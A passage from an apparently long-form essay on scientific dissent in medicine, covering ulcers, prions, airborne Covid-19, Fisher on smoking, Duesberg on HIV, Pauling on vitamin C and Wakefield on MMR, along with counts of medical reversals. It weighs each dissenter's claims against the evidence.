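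The physician Kimball Atwood argued in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that the popular story of the medical profession shunning the two men for years is a myth. Tanenbaum (2005) repeated a version of that story in *Delayed Gratification*, writing that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics for ulcers. But the *Lancet* published the findings, other laboratories quickly looked for the bacterium and found it, and the remaining doubts were ones a careful specialist should have had. Researchers also needed time to find drugs that worked, because a single antibiotic usually fails to clear the infection, and each trial had to follow its patients for a year to count the relapses. On this account, ten years from the main paper to the conference is about as fast as the evidence allowed.

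Marshall's experience was more mixed. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected his paper for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 submissions, and according to Good Morning America (2009), frustration at such responses led him to experiment on himself. However, one rejection does not amount to ostracism, and Atwood seems to be right about the researchers. Ordinary medical practice changed more slowly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that in 1995, a year after the conference, only about 5 per cent of ulcer patients were getting antibiotics.

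### An infectious protein

Scrapie is a fatal, contagious brain disease of sheep and goats. According to *The prion challenge to the `central dogma' of molecular biology, 1965-1991*, scientists had assumed since the 1930s that a virus caused it. Every infectious agent they understood carried genes made of DNA or RNA (the nucleic acids) and multiplied by copying them. Proteins had no known way of multiplying on their own.

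In the 1960s, the radiation biologist Tikvah Alper cast doubt on the assumption when she found that doses of ultraviolet light that would destroy any known virus left the scrapie agent infectious. In 1967 the mathematician J. S. Griffith suggested how a protein might multiply without genes. A protein the animal already makes might also fold into an abnormal shape, and molecules in that shape might make normal ones refold to match, as a seed crystal makes a solution crystallise. A few abnormal molecules could then convert all the rest.

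*Novel proteinaceous infectious particles cause scrapie* (Prusiner, 1982) set out six lines of evidence that the scrapie agent needs a protein to be infectious. One was that enzymes that digest protein weaken it. Five procedures that attack nucleic acids failed to inactivate it. Stanley Prusiner, a neurologist in San Francisco, called such agents prions.

Many scientists denounced the idea of an infectious protein as "heretical". One reason was the central dogma of molecular biology, the principle that the information for building a protein passes from nucleic acid to protein and never back. An infectious protein would violate this principle if it made its own genes, but Griffith's refolding protein does not, because the animal's own gene still specifies the amino acid chain and only the folding changes.

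Other objections were stronger. Five failed attempts to destroy a nucleic acid do not prove that none is there, since a protein coat could protect a small one, and Prusiner's paper left that possibility open. In *Scrapie agent*, Kimberlin (1982) weighed prions against virinos, hypothetical particles made of a small nucleic acid wrapped in host protein. Virinos could explain why scrapie has strains. When researchers infected genetically identical mice with different strains, each strain had its own incubation period and pattern of brain damage, which stayed the same as it passed from mouse to mouse. Genes easily explain that sort of inheritance, but a single protein with one fixed sequence seemed unable to.

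In 1985 researchers found that healthy animals carry the gene for the protein and make it all the time. Sceptics could take this to mean that the clumps of protein in sick brains were merely a result of the disease. But in 1989 a team that included Prusiner linked an inherited human brain disease, Gerstmann–Sträussler–Scheinker syndrome, to a mutation in the same gene. Other researchers had already given that disease to laboratory animals by injecting them with tissue from patients' brains. A virus does not easily explain a disease that is both inherited through a mutation and infectious.

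The most persuasive test used mice without the prion protein. If the protein was only a by-product of scrapie, these mice should still catch the disease, but if the infectious agent multiplied by converting the protein, they should be immune. Charles Weissmann's group in Zurich disabled the gene for the protein, and in 1993 Hansruedi Büeler and colleagues reported that the mice stayed free of symptoms for at least 13 months after infection, while ordinary mice all died within six. The result did not quite rule out a virus, which might need the protein to get into cells, but by then nobody had found one despite decades of searching.

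Prusiner won the Nobel Prize in 1997. His Nobel lecture, *Prions* (Prusiner, 1998), describes prions as having no nucleic acid and apparently consisting only of a modified protein. Some virologists thought the prize premature because nobody had yet made an infectious prion from pure protein.

In 2004 Giuseppe Legname, Prusiner and colleagues produced a piece of mouse prion protein in bacteria, which carry no scrapie, formed it into fibres and injected it into mice's brains. The mice fell ill after 380 to 660 days, but they had been engineered to make large amounts of the same fragment, and critics suspected they might have developed the disease anyway. In 2010 Fei Wang, Jiyan Ma and colleagues also made prion protein in bacteria, mixed it with a synthetic fat and RNA from the livers of healthy mice, and shook it repeatedly until it took on the abnormal form. Ordinary mice that received it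 became sick in about 130 days. The RNA seems to have helped the protein refold, but because it came from healthy animals, it is very unlikely to have supplied the genes of a scrapie virus.

The experiment on mice without the protein came 11 years after Prusiner's proposal, and the one on ordinary mice came 28 years after it. Most specialists had accepted the proposal long before the second experiment. They explain the existence of different strains by saying that the same chain can fold into several stable shapes, each of which copies itself. A few researchers still look for a virus, though their number has steadily shrunk, as HuffPost noted.

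### Covid-19 in the air

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It held that the virus travels mainly in respiratory droplets that infected people cough, sneeze or breathe out and that soon fall to the ground. *Could COVID-19 be airborne, and if so how do we protect ourselves?* (Joi, 2020) describes the same belief and gives the droplets' usual range as a few feet. The advice was therefore to stay at least a metre from other people, wash hands and clean surfaces. In an update of 29 June the WHO accepted airborne spread as possible mainly during medical procedures that produce fine sprays, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe.

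In 1910 the American public health official Charles Chapin argued that most infections pass by contact, partly to free doctors from the old theory that diseases spread through bad air. His view became standard, and infection-control specialists came to reserve the word "airborne" for a few diseases such as measles and tuberculosis. The positions were the reverse of those in Vienna, where Braun favored ventilation and Semmelweis, the dissenter, argued for handwashing.

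On 6 July 2020, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal to recognise airborne spread of SARS-CoV-2, with the support of 239 scientists from 32 countries. The scientists thought the evidence showed "beyond any reasonable doubt" that the virus spreads indoors in tiny particles, according to Heidt's *Scientists Urge Consideration of Airborne SARS-CoV-2 Transmission*. They asked for better ventilation and less crowding, in addition to hand-washing and distancing.

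Most of the well-known names on the list were not infectious disease doctors. Morawska is a physicist who directs an air quality laboratory in Brisbane. CIDRAP's *Global experts* notes that the laboratory is a WHO collaborating centre. Milton is a physician who studies how people breathe out viruses. EPFL's *239 scientists call for further COVID-19 measures* names two environmental scientists among the signatories. On Anderson's ladder of expertise, many of them would be on the fourth rung, as scientists from another field with a relevant skill. But they were on the top rung for one of the disputed questions, how long a droplet stays in the air, because that is a question of physics and they had spent their careers on it.

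The WHO and many infection-control manuals classed particles larger than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that fall within a metre or two of their source, and only smaller ones as airborne. The standard formula for a small sphere falling slowly through still air shows that this cutoff is too low. The table gives the time a drop of water takes to fall 1.5 metres, roughly the height of an adult's mouth.

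| Diameter | Time to fall 1.5 metres in still air |
| --- | --- |
| 5 micrometres | 33 minutes |
| 10 micrometres | 8 minutes |
| 20 micrometres | 2 minutes |
| 50 micrometres | 20 seconds |
| 100 micrometres | 6 seconds |

Real droplets also shrink as they dry, and moving air carries them along, so many stay up longer. A sensible cutoff for droplets that fall at once is therefore nearer 100 micrometres than 5. The engineer William Wells put the cutoff at about 100 in the 1930s. In 2021 a group including the aerosol scientist Linsey Marr and the historian Katherine Randall traced the 5-micrometre figure to tuberculosis research, in which only particles under about that size got deep enough into the lungs to start an infection. Later writers apparently mistook the size that reaches the deep lung for the size that floats.

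Correcting the number did not prove that people were catching covid from the air. Critics also argued that infected people passed the virus to only two or three others on average, against a dozen or more for measles, that most infections happened at close range, and that researchers had trouble finding live virus in air samples. The first two arguments are weak. Everyone agrees that tuberculosis is airborne, yet it spreads much less easily than measles, and tiny particles are most concentrated right in front of the person who breathes them out, just as cigarette smoke is. William Hanage, an epidemiologist cited in Harvard Chan School's *Scientists warn about airborne coronavirus infection*, said that people hear "airborne" and imagine the virus drifting down streets and through letter boxes, whereas it seemed most infectious in prolonged close contact indoors.

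In the spring of 2020, the lack of live virus in air samples was a fair objection to the view that COVID-19 was airborne, but outbreaks provided evidence for that view. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March, one singer with symptoms was in a room with 60 others for two and a half hours, and 52 of them fell ill, far more than could easily have caught it from large drops or shared chairs. Later that year, John Lednicky and colleagues grew live virus from air sampled between 2 and 4.8 metres from patients in a Florida hospital. This had been difficult partly because air samplers tend to destroy the virus. Animal experiments and spread between separate rooms in quarantine hotels also suggested airborne transmission. In April 2021, Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues collected ten such lines of evidence in the *Lancet*, none of which had been decisive alone.

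Morawska's first recommendation was to open windows, which costs so little that it was worth doing even for someone who thought she was probably wrong. Other precautions were more expensive. The BMJ reported that hospitals that recirculated their air might have to buy filters and ultraviolet lamps, which would take resources away from treating patients. That was a reason to want good evidence before buying them.

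The WHO changed its wording in stages. Three days after the appeal, it conceded that it could not rule out spread through the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. On 30 April 2021, about ten months after the appeal, it stated on its website that people can catch the virus by inhaling aerosols (tiny airborne particles) at short range, and that the virus can also spread further in poorly ventilated indoor spaces. In December 2021, about 17 months after the appeal, it used the word "airborne" for this on the same page. Soumya Swaminathan, who stepped down as the WHO's chief scientist in late 2022, said that it should have spoken of airborne spread much earlier.

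In April 2024, after consulting about 500 experts, the WHO published new terms for all diseases that spread through the air, with the agreement of the US, Chinese, European and African disease control agencies. The terms describe infected people as giving off "infectious respiratory particles" of any size, with no cut-off at 5 micrometres. Infection "through the air" happens either when someone inhales the particles, at any distance, or when particles land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. The WHO added that calling a disease airborne does not oblige hospitals to take the full precautions they use against measles, so the physicists' case settled how these diseases travel but not how much protection each one requires.

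## Minority views in biology and medicine that were refuted

Semmelweis was an assistant physician and Marshall a trainee doctor when they challenged the consensus in their fields. Some dissenters who turned out to be wrong were far more eminent. R. A. Fisher founded much of modern statistics, and Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes.

### Fisher on smoking and lung cancer

Fisher developed the theory of the randomised experiment and helped found population genetics. He had just retired from the chair of genetics at Cambridge when he joined the dispute about smoking, which involved both statistics and genetics. But he had done no research on lung cancer. Statistical Modeling's *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes the epidemiologist Paul Stolley, who thought Fisher had gone too far outside his field and knew very little about case-control studies, which compare the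 past habits of patients with those of similar people who don't have the disease.

By 1957 many studies had found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other people to have smoked. In letters reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, Fisher (1959) offered two explanations other than smoking causing cancer. An early stage of the cancer might make people want to smoke, or the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. He argued that a campaign to frighten the public about "the mild and soothing weed" was premature because nobody had excluded these explanations, though he did not say that either was true.

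Fisher had some evidence that genes influence smoking, and he was right about that. In a set of German twins, 12 of 51 identical pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. That difference could arise just because identical twins copy each other more. But in a British set, mostly of women, 27 identical pairs had grown up apart, and only 4 of them differed.

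Fisher also questioned a result in Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's 1950 case-control study. If smoke in the lungs causes cancer, the cancer patients should have inhaled more than the controls. Yet among the men who smoked, 62 per cent of the cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 68 per cent of the controls. Fisher remarked that inhalers could congratulate themselves on cutting their risk by a tenth. The Spectator's *The controversy over whether or not smoking causes lung cancer* judged that he had turned defence into attack.

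The most influential reply came in 1959 from Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*. They asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to do what Fisher wanted. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene causes the whole difference. Let *a* be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *b* the share of non-smokers who do. Carriers have a high risk of lung cancer, *H*, and everyone else has a low risk, *L*. Then

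smokers' risk = *aH* + (1 − *a*)*L*

non-smokers' risk = *bH* + (1 − *b*)*L*

If smokers get the disease *r* times as often, the first line equals *r* times the second. Moving the terms around gives

*aH* = *rbH* + *L*[*r*(1 − *b*) − (1 − *a*)]

The gene has to be commoner among smokers, so 1 − *b* is larger than 1 − *a*. Since *r* is more than 1, the square bracket is positive. Therefore *aH* is at least *rbH*, and dividing both sides by *bH* gives

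*a* / *b* ≥ *r*

Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. If a gene rather than smoking caused this difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and exactly nine times only if nobody without it ever got lung cancer. If the gene multiplied the risk by 20 and 5 per cent of non-smokers carried it, 87 per cent of smokers would have to carry it, about 17 times the proportion among non-smokers. Heavy smokers got lung cancer about 60 times as often as non-smokers, so at most one non-smoker in 60 could carry the gene.

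The gene must also raise the risk at least ninefold by itself, because smokers' average risk can't be above *H* and non-smokers' can't be below *L*. In *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, Poole notes that people often credit Cornfield with this part, but later writers proved it. Ding and VanderWeele (2014) strengthened the result in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*. With the risk ratio of 10.7 from a large American study, the gene's links to smoking and to cancer must each be at least 10.7-fold, and one of them must be at least 41-fold.

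This turns "there might be a hidden cause" into a claim about size that people can compare with what they know, though it doesn't prove that no such gene exists. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, had looked for psychological differences between smokers and non-smokers. The largest was a 2.6-fold difference in the share of people who said they very often felt like smashing things for no good reason.

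Other facts were also hard to explain with Fisher's theory. Burney (1959), then US Surgeon General, reported yearly lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. Former smokers had a lower risk, especially if they had stopped at least ten years before. Fisher replied that these facts only repeated the original association. That is partly fair, but the gene he proposed would then have to determine how many cigarettes people smoke and how long ago they stopped, as well as whether they smoke at all.

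Lung cancer deaths had also risen enormously within a few decades, much faster than a population's genes can change. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the actual rejection of the genetic hypothesis in the 1950s to this trend. Fisher admitted that his gene could not explain the rise, but said that smoking couldn't either, because women had taken up cigarettes in large numbers while the cancer was rising faster in men. He had overlooked the delay between taking up smoking and developing cancer. Women started about 30 years after men, and their death rates climbed steeply later in the century. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, was still arguing that the recorded rises in the two sexes were too closely synchronised for smoking to explain them.

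Geneticists later found a gene of roughly the kind Fisher had imagined. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe variants on chromosome 15 that affect smoking and also seem to affect lung cancer directly. Among people who smoke the same amount, two copies multiply the odds of lung cancer by 1.7. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, that effect alone would make smokers less than twice as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. The 1.7 may itself be mostly due to smoking, since *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* found no clear effect in people who had never smoked. In 2017 Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues found that when only one of two identical Nordic twins had smoked, the smoker was about five times as likely to get lung cancer.

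Another sceptic, the Mayo Clinic statistician Joseph Berkson, had a better objection than Fisher's. He noticed that smokers had higher death rates from almost every cause, and doubted that smoking could cause so many diseases. The table gives two rows from the American study, in deaths per 100,000 men a year.

| Cause of death | Smokers | Non-smokers | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
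| Lung cancer | 104 | 10 | 10.7 | 94 |
| Coronary artery disease | 879 | 516 | 1.7 | 363 |

Berkson thought that smoking's links with so many unrelated diseases must come from a flaw in the studies. Cornfield's group answered that causes should be judged by ratios, and that the ratio for heart disease was small. Poole shows that relying on ratios was a mistake. By the same algebra, the difference between the two groups' risks is (*a* − *b*)(*H* − *L*). Bad temper was 1.2 percentage points more common among smokers, and smokers' risk of dying of coronary disease during the study was 1.3 points higher. For bad temper to explain that, practically everyone who had it would have to die of coronary disease within four years. Smoking does cause heart disease, but the Surgeon General did not say so without qualification until 1979. Poole suspects that the preference for ratios contributed to the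 delay. Berkson was wrong about lung cancer, but he had seen something that the majority had missed.

Fisher kept lecturing about his theory, but according to Stolley he never organised a study to test it. He was a smoker and a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, and he died in 1962. Nobody can say how many people kept smoking because of him, since the cigarette companies were spreading doubt regardless. Cornfield's group suspected that the industry affected how people judged the evidence. They wrote that people would regard the same evidence against a new product, with no large industry behind it, as beyond dispute (quoted in Zwahlen 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*).

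### Duesberg on HIV and AIDS

Peter Duesberg was one of the world's leading experts on retroviruses, the group of viruses that includes HIV. Retroviruses copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. According to *Prof. Peter Duesberg* (Hehlmann, 2026), Duesberg and Peter Vogt discovered viral cancer genes in 1970, and Duesberg joined the US National Academy of Sciences in 1986.

The next year he published *Retroviruses as carcinogens and pathogens* (1987), which is mostly about cancer. He argued that retroviruses are common in healthy animals and people, where they usually lie dormant and provoke immunity, and that fewer than one infection in a thousand leads to leukaemia. He then applied the same reasoning to AIDS. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* quotes his conclusion that the virus was "not sufficient to cause AIDS" and that there was no good evidence it was necessary. He later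 blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and the first AIDS drug, AZT, and called HIV harmless.

In 1987 this was a reasonable challenge. Researchers could find active virus in only a tiny share of the T cells, the white blood cells that AIDS destroys, and patients fell ill years after infection, when they already had antibodies. Many of the first patients were gay men who used drugs or people who injected drugs, so the effects of the drugs were hard to separate from those of the virus.

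People with haemophilia provided a way to test whether HIV causes AIDS. Their blood lacks a protein needed for clotting, so they injected concentrates made from the plasma of thousands of donors, and only some batches contained HIV. *UK Infected Blood Inquiry* records that in February 1984 the virologist Richard Tedder still thought that repeated doses of foreign protein might be overwhelming these patients' immune systems. That idea was partly right, because haemophiliacs without HIV did have abnormal T cell counts, but it remained to be seen whether they were also dying as patients with HIV were.

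In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues reported on all 6,278 males with haemophilia in the UK between 1977 and 1991, of whom 1,227 had caught HIV. Among those with severe haemophilia, 8 in 1,000 died each year before 1985. Afterwards the rate stayed at 8 for patients without HIV but rose to 81 by 1991–92 for those with it. Between 1985 and 1992, 403 infected patients died, compared with 60 expected at the rates of uninfected patients. Duesberg blamed the deaths on clotting concentrates rather than HIV. But people with mild or moderate haemophilia use much less concentrate, and in 1991–92 those with HIV died at a rate of 85 per 1,000, almost the same as infected patients with severe haemophilia.

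AZT could not have caused the epidemic either, because doctors in the US had reported more than 25,000 AIDS cases before regulators licensed the drug in 1987. His doubts about the drug's value had more merit. In 1994 the Concorde trial, which followed about 1,750 people with HIV but no symptoms, found that starting AZT early did not help them live longer.

From 1996, doctors combined several drugs, including new ones that block an enzyme HIV needs to copy itself. If HIV were harmless, blocking it should not help a dying patient. Frank Palella and colleagues followed 1,255 American patients with very few T cells left. Between early 1995 and mid-1997, their death rate fell from 29.4 to 8.8 per 100 patients a year, and the patients who took the strongest combinations did best. Karetnikov (2015), in *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*, adds that untreated people with HIV die at much higher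 rates than people without it, the opposite of what one would expect if treatment were causing the deaths.

Duesberg published a popular book, *Inventing the AIDS Virus*, in 1996, and he still held his view long after most of his early sympathisers had dropped it. He died in January 2026. He had also proposed that cancer begins with cells that have the wrong number of chromosomes, and Scientific American's *When Pariahs Have Good Ideas* explained why the magazine would print an article by him on that idea while rejecting his claims about AIDS. That seems the right policy, because the cancer theory rested on separate evidence, though his record on HIV was a reason to check it carefully.

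South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, put Duesberg and other dissenters on an advisory panel in 2000, and his government delayed giving out AIDS drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated the cost in four steps:

1. They counted the people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005.
2. They estimated how many could feasibly have received them, given the drugs' falling prices and what neighbouring countries managed. By 2005 the drugs reached 23 per cent of those who needed them in South Africa, 71 per cent in Namibia and 85 per cent in Botswana.
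3. They took the difference as the number of people who went without, about 330,000.
4. They multiplied it by the average gain from treatment, 6.7 years of life, to get about 2.2 million years.

They added 35,000 babies who caught HIV because their mothers had not received a drug that reduces transmission, bringing the total loss to about 3.8 million years of life. Nicoli Nattrass instead compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that provided the drugs earlier than the national government did. She calculated that about 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had kept pace with the province.

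The two estimates agree well, though both depend on a guess about how fast a government with better advice would have acted. They also measure the harm done by the policy, for which Duesberg was only partly responsible. Mbeki listened to other dissenters, distrusted the drug companies, and worried about side effects.

### Pauling on vitamin C for cancer

Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, mainly for explaining chemical bonds, and the 1962 Peace Prize for campaigning against nuclear tests, but he had no medical training. His collaborator, the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron, had been giving large doses of vitamin C to patients with terminal cancer.

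In 1976 Cameron and Pauling compared 100 of Cameron's patients, who received 10 grams of vitamin C a day, with 1,000 past patients of the same age, sex and type of cancer. According to Zhang and Small, the patients on vitamin C lived for about 210 days after doctors judged them untreatable, and the others for about 50. By the reasoning that Cornfield used against Fisher, a hidden difference between the groups could explain this result only if it accounted for at least 100 days of survival, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

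The choice of when to start counting survival could have produced a difference that large. Suppose two patients have identical tumours and both die 300 days after diagnosis. One doctor decides on day 90 that the cancer is untreatable, and the other decides on day 250. Counting from the decision, the first patient "survived" for 210 days and the second for 50, though treatment made no difference to either. William DeWys of the US National Cancer Institute found signs that Cameron's patients had been labelled untreatable earlier in their illness than the comparison patients. More than a fifth of the comparison patients had died within a few days of being labelled untreatable, and none of Cameron's had.

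Settling the matter required a randomized trial. Edward Creagan and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic ran one, giving 150 patients with advanced cancer either 10 grams of vitamin C a day or a similar-tasting placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. In 1979 they reported on the 123 patients they could evaluate. Half the patients in each group had died within about seven weeks, and the survival curves were nearly identical.

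Pauling objected that most of these patients had already had chemotherapy, which might have damaged the immune system that vitamin C was supposed to help. Hardly any of Cameron's patients had. The objection was fair, and the clinic ran a second trial to address it. Charles Moertel and colleagues (1985) recruited 100 patients with advanced bowel cancer who had never had chemotherapy. Vitamin C again did no better than the placebo, and no patient's tumour shrank. Pauling then complained that the doctors had stopped the vitamin when the cancer progressed, after about two and a half months on average, whereas Cameron's patients took it until they died. But the cancer had progressed just as quickly in the vitamin group as in the placebo group, and Pauling had no controlled trial of his own. He accused the Mayo doctors of misrepresenting his work, and he recommended large doses until he died in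 1994.

One difference between the studies did matter. Cameron usually began with about ten days of vitamin C by drip, while the Mayo patients only swallowed it. In 2004 Sebastian Padayatty and colleagues showed that, because the gut absorbs a limited amount, even the largest tolerable oral dose would bring the concentration in the blood to about 220 micromoles per litre, compared with about 13,400 for a drip of 50 grams. Concentrations that high can kill cancer cells in the laboratory.

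Trials of vitamin C drips have had mixed results. Feng Wang and colleagues (2022) added them to chemotherapy for 442 patients with advanced bowel cancer, and the disease stayed in check for a median of 8.6 months with vitamin C and 8.3 months without it. In 2024 Kellie Bodeker and colleagues reported a trial in 34 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer. Median survival was 16 months with the drips and chemotherapy, and 8.3 months with chemotherapy alone. Because the trial was so small, its result justifies a bigger trial but not yet treating patients with the drips. A success would not vindicate the 1976 paper, whose comparison would still be worthless, but it would show that the Mayo trials, which tested only vitamin C pills, had ruled out less than doctors thought.

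The direct harm was probably modest, since vitamin C is cheap and 10 grams a day mostly causes stomach trouble. The danger is greater when people take a vitamin instead of effective treatment. Skyler Johnson and colleagues (2018) found that patients with curable cancers who chose only alternative medicine were 2.5 times as likely to die during the study as similar patients who had standard treatment. Their study covered all kinds of alternative medicine and, like Pauling's, did not assign patients to treatments at random.

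### Wakefield on the MMR vaccine and autism

Andrew Wakefield, a surgeon by training, specialized in bowel disease at the Royal Free Hospital in London but had no expertise in autism or in measuring the risks of vaccines. In February 1998, he and 12 colleagues reported in the *Lancet* on 12 children who had bowel trouble and had lost skills such as speech. The parents of eight of them said the problems began soon after the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Wakefield and his colleagues acknowledged in the paper that they had not proved a link, but at the press conference he recommended separate vaccines.

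The parents' accounts were worth investigating, because some children with autism do lose words in their second year and diagnoses were rising. But nearly all children in Britain had the vaccine early in that same year, so many would have regressed shortly afterwards by chance. Suppose that doctors vaccinate 600,000 children a year, that 1 in 200 of them has autism, and that a quarter of those with autism regress at some point in the following 12 months. About 60 of those 750 children would regress within a month of the injection even if it were harmless. Eight such children, with no comparison group, are therefore no evidence that the vaccine causes autism.

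The sample was also not what it seemed. The journalist Brian Deer reported in 2004 that a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, and that some of the children were the lawyer's clients. The payments eventually came to more than £400,000. Wakefield had also applied for a patent on a measles vaccine of his own. The journal's readers knew none of this. Ten of his co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation that March. In January 2010 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found that he had acted dishonestly and had put children through invasive tests without proper approval. The *Lancet* retracted the paper within days, and the council struck him off in May. Deer then compared the paper with the children's medical records and found that it had misreported or altered facts in all 12 cases. (The council also struck off the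 senior clinician, John Walker-Smith, but a judge overturned that decision in 2012 because the council's reasoning was inadequate.)

Fraud is a reason to ignore the paper, but it doesn't show that the vaccine is safe. To test whether it is, researchers followed large numbers of children. Kreesten Madsen, Anders Hviid and their colleagues used Denmark's national registers, and Anjali Jain and colleagues used American insurance records to study children who had an older sibling. The last column of the table gives the vaccinated children's risk of autism divided by the unvaccinated children's, with the 95 per cent confidence interval.

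| Study | Children | Group compared | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madsen, 2002 | 537,303 | All | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
| Hviid, 2019 | 657,461 | All | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |
| Jain, 2015 | 95,727 | Older sibling without autism | 1.12 (0.78 to 1.59) |
| Jain, 2015 | 95,727 | Older sibling with autism | 0.56 (0.31 to 1.01) |

The figures from Jain's group are for children who had received two doses by the age of five. About 1 per cent of the children in the larger Danish study had autism, so the upper limit of its confidence interval, 1.02, would mean about two extra cases for every 10,000 children vaccinated.

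A critic could raise Fisher's objection against the vaccine studies too. The vaccine was not assigned at random, and parents who notice early signs of autism may refuse it, which would hide a real harm. Families with an autistic child did vaccinate their younger children less often. But Cornfield's inequality also applies here. If the vaccine doubled the risk of autism and a hidden factor lowered the hazard ratio in the Danish data to 0.93, that factor would have to be more than twice as common among unvaccinated children and would have to more than double the risk. An older sibling with autism is the obvious candidate, but among children who had one, vaccination was not associated with a higher risk.

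Wakefield moved to the United States, denied any fraud and in 2016 directed a film, *Vaxxed*, that accused the government of a cover-up. In England the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04, below the roughly 95 per cent needed to prevent measles outbreaks. Measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. In 2006 a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of acute measles since 1992. Some of the blame belongs to newspapers and politicians who treated the question as open long after the first large studies.

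The US government reopened the question of whether vaccines cause autism on 19 November 2025. On the instructions of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on the subject, which had told parents that there was no link. The new text called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk, under an agreement with the senator who chairs the health committee. The new text went beyond Wakefield's claim about MMR, since it relied mainly on vaccines that babies receive in their first year, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Researchers have studied those less than MMR.

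The gap is smaller than the page suggested. Many infant vaccines contain aluminium salts, which critics suspect of causing autism. In July 2025 Niklas Andersson, Hviid and colleagues reported on 1.2 million Danish children who had received different amounts. Each extra milligram was associated with a 7 per cent lower risk of autism. No study, whatever its size, can exclude a very small effect, so "not ruled out" would apply to every vaccine. Treating that remaining possibility as a sign of harm is the error Stolley saw in Fisher, who treated an explanation as probable because it was possible.

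In December 2025 the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed the research since 2010 and again found no causal link. A parent who followed Anderson's advice to look up what leading scientific bodies say would have found the CDC and the WHO in conflict. A minister had ordered the change to the CDC's text, and no new study had prompted it. He had no authority over the WHO committee or the Danish researchers. By Miller's test, political pressure explains the CDC's statement better than knowledge does, but it cannot explain the committee's.

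## How often accepted medical views are overturned

The eight disputes in the last two sections are famous, so they cannot show how often a medical consensus is wrong. Estimating the rate requires collecting accepted claims without regard to how they turned out, then counting how many were overturned.

### Counting reversals in journals

A medical reversal occurs when better studies show that an established practice does not work or does harm. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) looked for reversals in all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. It counted one whenever an existing practice proved no better than a lesser treatment. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) did the same for randomised trials in that journal from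 2011 to 2017, and in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) covered three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

| Count | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
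| Haslam and colleagues (cancer) | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report reversals in 13 per cent of all the trials they reviewed, and Haslam and colleagues report them in 4 per cent. Both sets of trials include trials of new treatments, which cannot produce a reversal.

These percentages are failure rates among the treatments researchers chose to test, not among all accepted treatments. Researchers seldom pay for a trial of something nobody doubts, and no ethics committee would let them withhold insulin from children with type 1 diabetes. Suppose doctors have 1,000 established practices, and researchers test the 200 that look most doubtful and find that 40 per cent (80) fail. If 2 per cent of the other 800 would also fail, the rate for all 1,000 is just under 10 per cent. If 20 per cent would, it is 24 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because researchers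 have not tested the other 800.

Journal editors probably also prefer a trial that overturns standard practice to one that confirms it, which would inflate the count of reversals. But companies have little reason to test products that already sell, which reduces the count. They were the sole funders of 9 per cent of the reversal trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, whereas industry funded 35 to 49 per cent of the trials on the main American register. Many trials with disappointing results are never published, which reduces the count further.

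A reversal can be weaker than the word suggests, because "no better" often means "not clearly better in this trial". In one of the 396 reversals, researchers gave 1,050 pregnant smokers either nicotine or placebo patches. Among the women given nicotine, 9.4 per cent stopped smoking, compared with 7.6 per cent of those given placebos, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a near doubling of the odds of quitting. In another, women who had yearly mammograms in their forties were 17 per cent less likely to die of breast cancer, but the difference could have been due to chance. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force went back to recommending mammograms from the age of 40.

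Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their list of reversals against systematic reviews, which pool the trials on a question. They removed 19 candidates that a review contradicted. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and there were no reviews of the other 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals would cut their reversal rate from 24 to 13 per cent.

### How long recommendations and conclusions last

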